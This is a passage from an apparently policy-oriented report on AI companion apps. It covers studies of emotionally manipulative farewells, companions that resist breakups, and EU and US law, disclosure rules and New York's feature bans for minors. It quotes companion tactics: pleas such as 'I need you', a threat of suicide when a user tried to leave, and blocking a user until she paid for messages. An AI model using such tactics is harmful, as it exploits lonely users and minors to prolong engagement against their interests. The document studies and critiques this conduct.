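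Goutbeek goes further, proposing that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on deceptive and addictive design, restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. The restriction would remove much of the financial incentive to prolong conversations, but subscription companies would still benefit from users' attachment. Applying it to ChatGPT would raise the same privacy problem as defining companions by use, unless OpenAI removed advertising for everyone. Free users might then get a worse service or have to pay.

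### Why companies might hold back

Companies have their own reasons to limit engagement. With flat subscriptions, long conversations cost them money. Flattery can damage their reputation, as it did OpenAI's in April 2025, and lawsuits can be expensive even if no court finds the company liable. Users who want advice need to trust it, and they may prefer a more honest competitor if they find their chatbot too agreeable.

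These reasons are strongest when the problem is visible. People can post a chatbot's ridiculous compliment online, and a family's lawyers can show a judge a transcript. But if a slightly warmer manner raises return visits by 1%, users may never notice the change, and the company will have counted it as an improvement in its tests.

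## Where emotional support ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons. A message that brings users back isn't necessarily manipulative, since useful advice and a story that breaks off at an exciting moment also bring them back.

Persuasion gives reasons. If a companion tells a student, "You wanted eight hours of sleep before the exam", she can check whether that is true and decide whether it matters. Comfort often contains no reasons, but someone who says a kind word to a person who is crying responds to a feeling that person already has and asks for nothing in return. Novelists deliberately frighten readers or make them cry over events that never happened, but readers have agreed to this and can close the book.

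### Four tests for a farewell

Philosophers and lawyers commonly judge whether an influence is manipulative by asking whether it deceives, bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons, exploits a weakness, or conflicts with the person's interests. They disagree about which of these matters most. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. The philosopher Robert Noggle asks whether someone is trying to give another person a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt about something that isn't wrong.

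No single test is enough to identify manipulation. People planning a surprise party deceive the guest of honour, and soft music in a restaurant bypasses diners' reasoning, but few would object to either. The case for calling something manipulation is stronger when it meets several tests. The table applies the tests to three things a companion might say when a user leaves.

| | "Goodnight" | "I'll miss you" | "You're leaving already? I need you." |
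|---|---|---|---|
| Does it deceive? | No | It claims a feeling, though many users will take it as a courtesy | It claims a need that the software doesn't have |
| Does it bypass reasons? | No | Slightly, but it asks for nothing | Yes, it applies pressure and gives no reason that concerns the user |
| Does it exploit a weakness? | No | Possibly, if the user is a child or very lonely | Yes, politeness and the wish to help |
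| Does it conflict with the user's interest? | No | Only if it draws the user back against their better judgement | Usually, because the user has just decided to go |

"I'll miss you" is the borderline case. It is as false as the plea, but the user can leave without refusing anything.

Delaying a departure can also be in the user's interest. If someone's goodbye hints at suicide, a chatbot that asks "Before you go, are you safe?" delays them for a good reason that they can understand. A rule against any message that prolongs a conversation would forbid that question too.

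### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Users of companion apps often say goodbye, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. In long conversations the share could exceed half.

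The team then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 responses from each app, each from a new account or conversation. Two of the researchers judged whether each response was manipulative.

The paper reports manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's responses, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

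The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. This is also the mildest, since human hosts say "You're leaving already?" to be polite. But even if these messages don't count as manipulation, about a quarter of responses from the five apps used another tactic.

The audit is also harder to interpret for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers picked popular characters at random. If a character's author made him possessive, a possessive reply is weak evidence of the company's intentions. Replika has no such library of characters, so its 31% is better evidence of how a company's own companion behaves.

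### What the pleas achieved

To test whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye and randomly received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit it.

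| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative responses in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
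| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

Some responses in the audit used more than one tactic, and another 3% simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

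Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The increases were large in relative terms, partly because people hardly ever stayed after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective message gained about 80 seconds. It had an advantage over the others because it withheld something, which almost required a reply.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time or messages. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing". Anger was associated with more messages but not with more time, apparently because people wrote short retorts. The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence that the messages worked, because the researchers assigned messages at random but could only ask people how they felt. They also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were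 leaving, and 43% of participants were polite about it.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment. The team estimated that the added curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time.

The results on quitting may matter most to companies. Claims of need and the grabbed arm made people much more inclined to quit, so the market might eventually discourage these tactics. "You're leaving already?" and "one more thing" did not, although people recognised both as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest therefore had no measurable effect on their intention to quit. However, people were reporting their intentions about an imaginary app. Real users might tolerate more from a companion they like, or tire of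 a tactic when it is repeated.

### Companions that resist a breakup

People who have talked to Jessie for 15 minutes have little to lose by leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied a much more involved group, 16 young adults from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. They were 18 to 25, except for one who had just turned 26. They had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, but also ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each gave an interview of about an hour, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories.

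Many of the companions expressed needs. One woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved him and would not accept her answer when she swore that she did. When a man mentioned being tired of studying, the conversation turned to his companion's stated worry that he would stop talking to her when his life improved, and he asked her what was wrong. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's emotional farewell made her second-guess the decision.

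In the worst case, a Character.AI companion belittled a woman and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. She knew the companion wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

One participant's AI boyfriend would block her when they quarrelled. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

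Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and maintain relationships so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The study shows that these tactics occur, but not how often. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people because they had posted about their relationships, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. They also describe the companions as designed to retain users, but interviews with users can't establish what the designers intended.

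### Simulated need and the wish to give care

De Freitas has since proposed an explanation for why a companion's apparent distress could be so effective. Psychologists who study attachment distinguish two motivational systems: the attachment system, which makes people seek comfort when they are upset, and the caregiving system, which makes them offer comfort when someone else seems upset. People can become attached to a celebrity or a favourite blanket, but neither asks to be looked after. A companion that says "I need you" activates both systems at once. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

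The caregiving account would also explain how companions could displace human contact. Users would give the companion some of the care they would otherwise give to friends or family, whereas the usual explanation is that they have had enough company or prefer to avoid difficult people. De Freitas suspects that adolescents and older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially susceptible.

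The interviews fit this account, but the experiments with Jessie offer it little support. "Please don't leave, I need you!" was among the least effective tactics, and guilt explained none of the results. But the team had expected guilt to matter little after such a short acquaintance, so the experiments don't refute the account either.

Two predictions remain untested. If researchers increase people's attachment to a companion, for instance through weeks of personalised conversation, its pleas not to leave should keep them in the conversation longer. And if companion use reduces contact with other people, feelings of responsibility and guilt towards the AI should account for part of the reduction, even among users equally attached to it.

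Caring for something that can't suffer isn't bad in itself. Children look after dolls, and some adults may feel better for having something that seems to depend on them. De Freitas does not want to prevent attachment, and would keep the warmth, availability and empathy of AI companions but remove the distress they simulate when a user tries to leave.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has three main elements: a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; a material distortion of someone's behaviour; and significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

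The purpose of the technique is harder to identify than the technique itself. De Freitas and colleagues compare farewell tactics to the subliminal techniques in the Act, but those work beyond a person's awareness, whereas users can plainly see a message such as "I need you." "Purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" fits better. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by the AI Accountability Lab based on the audit by Rauh and colleagues, argues that choosing design elements already known to be manipulative is enough to indicate intent. This is convincing for a subscription button that somebody designed, but less so for a sentence that a model generated, perhaps because it had learned from many novels about clingy lovers. A regulator would have a much stronger case with internal documents showing that the company knew its companions produced such pleas and kept the behaviour because it raised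 engagement.

To prove distortion, the regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act covers techniques that have this effect as well as those that aim at it. The experiment with Jessie used random assignment, so it shows that the messages caused people to stay. But most of those who replied repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that their judgement was intact and that they were mainly being polite.

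Significant harm is the hardest element to prove, since losing a minute of an evening is not enough. The Act's introductory recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that a year of pleas had harmed someone's sleep, friendships or mental health. The regulator would need evidence that separates the effect of the pleas from everything else in the person's life, and nobody has yet run a long-term study of this kind.

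The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these bans. According to Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, companions designed to increase user engagement without manipulation are among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. A warm companion is therefore generally lawful under Article 5.

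Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines interpret vulnerability broadly, including emotional susceptibility, and give addictive reinforcement schedules as an example of exploitation. Still, the vulnerability must come from one of the listed sources. A 14-year-old is covered because of her age, but a lonely 40-year-old with a good job might not be.

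### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, may be a better fit because it doesn't require significant harm. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made. If a practice foreseeably affects consumers who are especially vulnerable because of age, credulity or a mental or physical infirmity, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

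The directive applies only to "transactional decisions", which include buying a subscription. The Commission's guidance extends the term to continuing to use a service, such as scrolling through a feed, so staying in a chat could also count. A regulator would still have to convince a court that one needy sentence significantly impairs an average adult's freedom to close an app.

The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion that begs a user not to cancel makes a similar appeal to pity, though a human salesperson's job might really be at risk. The ban probably doesn't apply as written, because the companion isn't talking about anyone's livelihood.

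### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

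Software that says "I need you" may not mislead a reasonable adult, since most users know that it has no needs, but some do come to believe such claims. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study asked her AI companion whether he would find her if he entered the real world. He assured her that he would, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". If a company aims its product at a group such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

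The FTC has acted against false displays of affection before, when it sued the dating company Match Group for encouraging people to subscribe with notifications that someone was interested in them, some of which came from fraudulent accounts. Chen and Hiniker report that a permanent order restricted Match's deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. Unlike Match's users, who believed a real person had written to them, most companion users know they are talking to software.

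Unfairness doesn't depend on what the user believes. It is hard to show, however, that the injury is substantial and that users could not avoid it by closing the app. A plea that leads to a payment is therefore much easier to challenge than one that takes a minute of the user's time, and the AI boyfriend whose quarrels used up his girlfriend's free messages would make a better test case than Jessie.

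The complaint against Replika focuses on commercial practices of this sort. According to Encode, it filed the complaint with the FTC in January 2025 alongside the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project, alleging deceptive and unfair practices by Replika's owner, Luka. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports the allegation that Replika sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the premium version, and suggested upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. The groups also accused the company of misrepresenting research and inventing testimonials. *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) describes a broader charge that Replika's human-like design deceives users into unhealthy attachments.

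These allegations come from campaigners, and the FTC does not have to act on their complaint. The claims about advertising are the easiest to prove because the FTC can compare an advertisement with the study it cites. The claim about attachment is the hardest to prove because the same design also provides the companionship that users want.

The FTC's own activity has mostly concerned children or AI companies in general. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department because of risks to children, but gave no details of its findings, as EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) notes. That September the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm to children.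 Of the six apps in the farewell audit, only Character.AI belonged to one of these companies. The FTC used a power intended for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible violations of consumer law, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). This wider investigation could lead to penalties, but the FTC has not described the conduct at issue, and nothing public suggests that it includes farewells.

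Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, has been wary of regulating feelings. In a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, he warned against creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", as Chow reports. Yet in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which developers would probably be deceiving consumers if they steered a model's outputs, without clear disclosure, towards goals that users don't expect. The proposal concerns accuracy, but the same logic could apply to a companion that a company had secretly trained to delay goodbyes. A company could comply by disclosing the practice, although few would want to tell users about it.

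Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the First Amendment protects such steering as a form of editing. It cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full protection as speech. A company could make the same argument for a companion's lines. The government has more freedom to regulate misleading commercial speech, so the outcome would depend largely on whether a court regarded "Don't cancel, I need you" as a sales pitch or as dialogue.

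### When users ask for jealousy

Many people choose fiction about possessive lovers, and some want to take part in it. A user who writes a jealous vampire into a story is not being manipulated when the chatbot plays the character that way. A law that treated every jealous line as a harmful technique would ban chatbots from producing dialogue that is allowed in romance novels.

But a user who agrees to a story hasn't thereby agreed to let it interfere with decisions outside it. The pirate captain can beg his first mate not to leave the ship, because the first mate is a character and the user decides what he does. If the captain begs the user not to close the app, he is trying to influence what a real person does. The farewells in the audit included "I think I'll log off now", which makes sense only as a remark about the app. The experiment included "I'm going to head off now", which is more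 ambiguous because a character might say it too.

Users also can't consent to something they don't know about. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had chosen a character from a book she hadn't read, and he had seemed a gentleman at first. When he later made sexual remarks during an ordinary scene, she told him to stop, clearly withdrawing any consent she had given by choosing him. He apologised and then did it again.

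A provider could respect both kinds of user by letting characters be as dramatic as the user likes within the story, but having them accept a clear request to leave the app. This would briefly interrupt the fiction, which some users would find irritating. An adult who wants to hear pleas to stay even then could turn them on in the settings, much as people ask a friend to nag them about going to the gym. It would be hard to call the pleas manipulation if they were just as easy to turn off. For minors, New York's second law already forbids some emotional appeals.

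## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The mildest limit on AI companions is a required notice that the user is talking to a machine. The companion's behavior doesn't have to change. A chatbot playing a pirate captain can still beg the user to stay, as long as a line on the screen states that no human is writing its words. The notice takes only a moment to read, which helps explain why the EU's AI Act and all twelve state companion laws counted in September 2026 include a disclosure rule.

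### Who gets a notice, and how often

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell every user, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

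New York's law covers only some chatbots. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT. If that argument succeeded, the law would not require OpenAI to notify even someone who confides in ChatGPT every night.

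California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires operators to give users in general a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. New York's law has no such condition. Adults using an app that openly advertises AI companions might therefore never get a notice in California. An early draft of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, required notices at the start and every three hours without limiting them to minors. The final law requires the three-hour reminder, which must also suggest a break, only for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

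Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Only the Attorney General can enforce New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Both laws also require operators to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many referrals they made.

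Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state laws require a clear and conspicuous disclosure, some only at the start and others throughout long conversations. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Washington's law sets the strictest limits on what the chatbot itself may say. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human to any user, or from producing any output that conflicts with the notice. This makes sense when a user sincerely asks whether the companion is human. But the law has no general exception for fiction, so a companion playing a pirate captain would breach the rule, if a regulator read it literally, by saying he is a man of flesh and blood.

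In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. Many companies had expected a delay because the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

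Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, worried that this exception might free ChatGPT and many companion apps from the duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) largely remove that risk. They limit the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that the user is talking to a machine, and exclude products open to a general public that includes children and other vulnerable people. One prominent notice is usually enough, but companions will probably need periodic reminders. The guidelines are not binding and set no interval for the reminders.

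| Rule | Who gets the notice | First notice | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | Every user of a covered companion | Start of the interaction, at most daily | Every 3 hours |
| California, users in general | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | No time given | None |
| California, known minors | Users the operator knows to be minors | No time given | Every 3 hours, with a suggested break |
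| Twelve state laws, common core | Users of covered bots, sometimes on conditions | Varies | Varies |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Every user | Start of the interaction | Every 3 hours |
| Washington, minors | Known minors, and users of bots directed to minors | Start of the interaction | Every hour |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Everyone who deals directly with the AI, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | Probably, for companions |

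Character.AI's users reportedly averaged 93 minutes a day, well short of three hours. In a single 93-minute session, a user in New York would see the opening notice but no reminder, while a 14-year-old in Washington would see one reminder. Heavier users would see more reminders, but *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California's law does not explain what counts as a "continuing" interaction. If a break for dinner restarts the three-hour count, a teenager there could talk for five hours in an evening without a reminder.

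### The argument for disclosure

Washington's legislature found that companions may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction for minors, and that this could lead to emotional dependency. As a protection against attachment, a notice depends on three premises:

1. Users are mistaken about what they are talking to.
2. A notice corrects the mistake.
3. Users who know the truth become less attached, or come to less harm.

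The European Commission's more modest stated aim is to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust accordingly. A notice could achieve some of this even if it didn't affect attachment.

### Most users already know

Most people who use companion apps already know that they are talking to a machine. The research institute Data & Society spent over a year talking to chatbot users, clinicians and developers about emotional support. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that participants knew they were not talking to a human and found comfort anyway. Interviews like these can't show how common confusion is, partly because someone who believes that a chatbot is a person is unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot users. But people have knowingly confided in chatbots since Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy with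 ELIZA.

The British trial supports the same conclusion. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The wording regularly reminded participants that they were talking to an AI, yet their sadness grew over the month. This shows that attachment can grow in people who know they are talking to an AI. Because everyone got the same wording, the trial can't show whether they would have become more attached without it.

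Young children are an important exception. A 2026 Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys, cited in ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*, found that young children cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people. Adults can be mistaken too, especially when a bot contacts them first on social media or by phone.

### What a notice changes

A notice can have a large effect when people actually believe they are talking to a human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers became curt and ended calls sooner.

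A companion user who chose the app, named the character and pays for it each month learns nothing new from a notice that it is a machine. *Beyond humanism* describes how users who know they are talking to a computer can still feel they are talking to "someone". A notice can correct a false belief but may do little to change a feeling that doesn't depend on one. Repeating the notice may not help, since people stop noticing banners they see every day, a risk the Commission's guidelines acknowledge.

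A better argument for reminding users who already know they are talking to a machine is that they may not have this in mind when deep in a conversation, and an interruption gives them a chance to stop. New York's government describes the reminders partly as a way to interrupt extended use, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). But if the pause is what helps, "You have been chatting for three hours" might work just as well and would be less likely to hurt someone who is lonely.

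### Knowing it is a machine may not reduce attachment

In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) tested part of the third premise. They told some of their 98 participants that they would chat with a chatbot and the rest that they would chat with a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Participants discussed either their feelings or plain facts. Talking about feelings had similar emotional and relational benefits whether people believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results give no sign that believing one's partner is a chatbot prevents closeness.

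Believing that they are talking to a machine may even make people confide more. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a human did. Frei and Sparzynski report that people who know a chatbot is artificial may trust it more and tell it more about themselves, especially if they are socially anxious.

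In an opinion paper of February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo used findings like these to argue against mandatory reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper. They argue that people confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge or gossip, and that confiding makes them feel closer to it, so a reminder that it isn't human could strengthen the bond. It could also distress isolated people by reminding them that their main source of support is not a person. Their gravest concern is that a suicidal user might wish to join the companion in its own reality. They cite one young person whose final message expressed this wish, but this doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

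A doctoral student who uses chatbots told The State News that a reminder that he was talking to a machine would make him feel "really miserable" (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026). The American Psychological Association, by contrast, encourages developers to build in regular reminders. The student was imagining his reaction, and the opinion paper is not a trial. Neither side has shown how months of reminders affect companion users.

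Experiments in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they knew a message came from AI. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason companions relieved loneliness in De Freitas's experiments. If a reminder reduces that feeling, it might weaken both users' attachment and their relief from loneliness.

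This makes it hard to decide when reminders should appear. Oduro wants them during emotionally heavy exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering whether to limit them to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm at such moments and want research on when to pause them. A trial could randomly assign regular users to reminders during emotional conversations, reminders at other times or no reminders, and compare loneliness, distress and time spent with the companion. Researchers would learn much less from a trial of New York's three-hour schedule, because many participants would never see a reminder after the first notice.

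### Three messages in one

Disclosure rules tend not to distinguish between three statements about a companion: that it is software, that it does not feel, and that it may not act in the user's interest. Most users already know the first. The second corrects a less obvious mistake, and the third is more about the company behind the chatbot than the chatbot itself.

An early version of New York's companion law, New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), included the second message. It would have required a notice in large bold capitals stating that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law dropped this sentence. North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would go further by requiring companions to disclose that they are statistical models that do not experience love or lust.

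Such a notice would inform more people than the first message does. In McStay's survey, 77% of British teenagers who used companions knew that AI cannot feel, but the other 23% did not say so. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on chatbots that encourage exercise, found that many participants took a chatbot's conversational cues as evidence of real emotional or social capacities. Still, if the companion then addresses a user by name and says "I missed you", it contradicts the notice. Some states therefore also forbid companions to claim emotions when they talk to minors.

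The third message would be most useful to users who already know the first. A user can know that Replika is software without realizing that the company gains when users find it hard to leave. They may also assume that what they say is confidential. Reminding these users that Replika is software could make it seem safer than it is. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius warn that people reminded that a chatbot is artificial may share intimate information without the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer, according to WUWM (2026).

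None of the notice rules compared here requires the third message. Oduro comes closest to proposing it, with notices about a system's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. A short version of the third message might read: "We earn more if you keep your subscription, and we store what you write." This would be true of many apps, and a user could act on it.

But disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A companion company might similarly feel freer to encourage attachment after warning users about it.

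### What a notice does well

A notice almost completely solves the problem for someone who doesn't know they are talking to a machine. The sales experiment shows how much knowing this can affect people's decisions. Washington's rule that a chatbot must not claim to be human, even when asked, covers the most important case, where a user has begun to doubt and wants a straight answer. The Commission's guidelines similarly require disclosure when a user asks what the system is or seems confused about it.

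Children also benefit if they get the notice in words they understand. California's rule for minors applies only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks may not have to give a 12-year-old any more notice than an adult. Washington's law also covers products directed to minors, and Oregon's applies when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Gluck suggests that some companies may give everyone hourly notices because that is simpler than keeping separate schedules for adults and minors.

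Notices also cost little to add, and a regulator can check for them by opening the app. They raise fewer free speech objections than a ban on certain outputs, because the company can still publish whatever its chatbot writes. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising to prevent deception, if the requirement is not unduly burdensome. "You are not communicating with a human" fits that description well, but "It does not feel" is easier to dispute, and a company would contest having to announce that its product may not serve the user's interests.

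The federal government could still challenge laws that require even a simple notice. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

A company that tells users they are talking to a machine must still comply with other laws. SB 243 states that its duties do not relieve operators of obligations under other laws, and the Commission's guidelines make the same point about Article 50. A company can therefore still break the law if its companion tells users each day that it is software but later manipulates them into paying.

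## Banning particular human-like features

A feature ban can prohibit a companion from telling a 13-year-old that it missed her, which a disclosure rule would allow. New York's second companion law, S9051B, consists mostly of such bans. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

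### How New York's law works

The enacted text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". An operator (whoever provides the chatbot to users) may offer these features to someone in New York only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that they aren't one. A company that never asks about age meets only the first condition, so it must withhold the features from all its New York users. Adults therefore can't use them until they pass an age check.

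Until state regulations settle the details, operators must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. An operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

The law exempts only internal business systems and bots confined to customer service or to efficiency, research or technical assistance. It does not exempt bots for education, games or health care.

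The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits from the violation, and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so if a thousand children each receive one forbidden reply, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $25 million.

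### The twelve features

Eleven of the twelve items fall into seven groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Group | What the law forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to feel | Suggesting that the bot is a person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I was so sad when you left" |
| Relationships | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "You're my best friend" |
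| Opinions and emotional appeals | Outputs framed as the bot's personal opinions, even on request, or as emotional appeals | "Personally, I'd break up with him" |
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I talk to" |
| Questions about feelings | Unprompted emotional questions or remarks that go beyond a direct response to the user | "You seem down tonight. What's wrong?" |
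| Memory | Using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session | "Are things any better with your dad?" |
| Harmful content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement above safety guardrails; sexually explicit material | "Don't tell your parents about us" |

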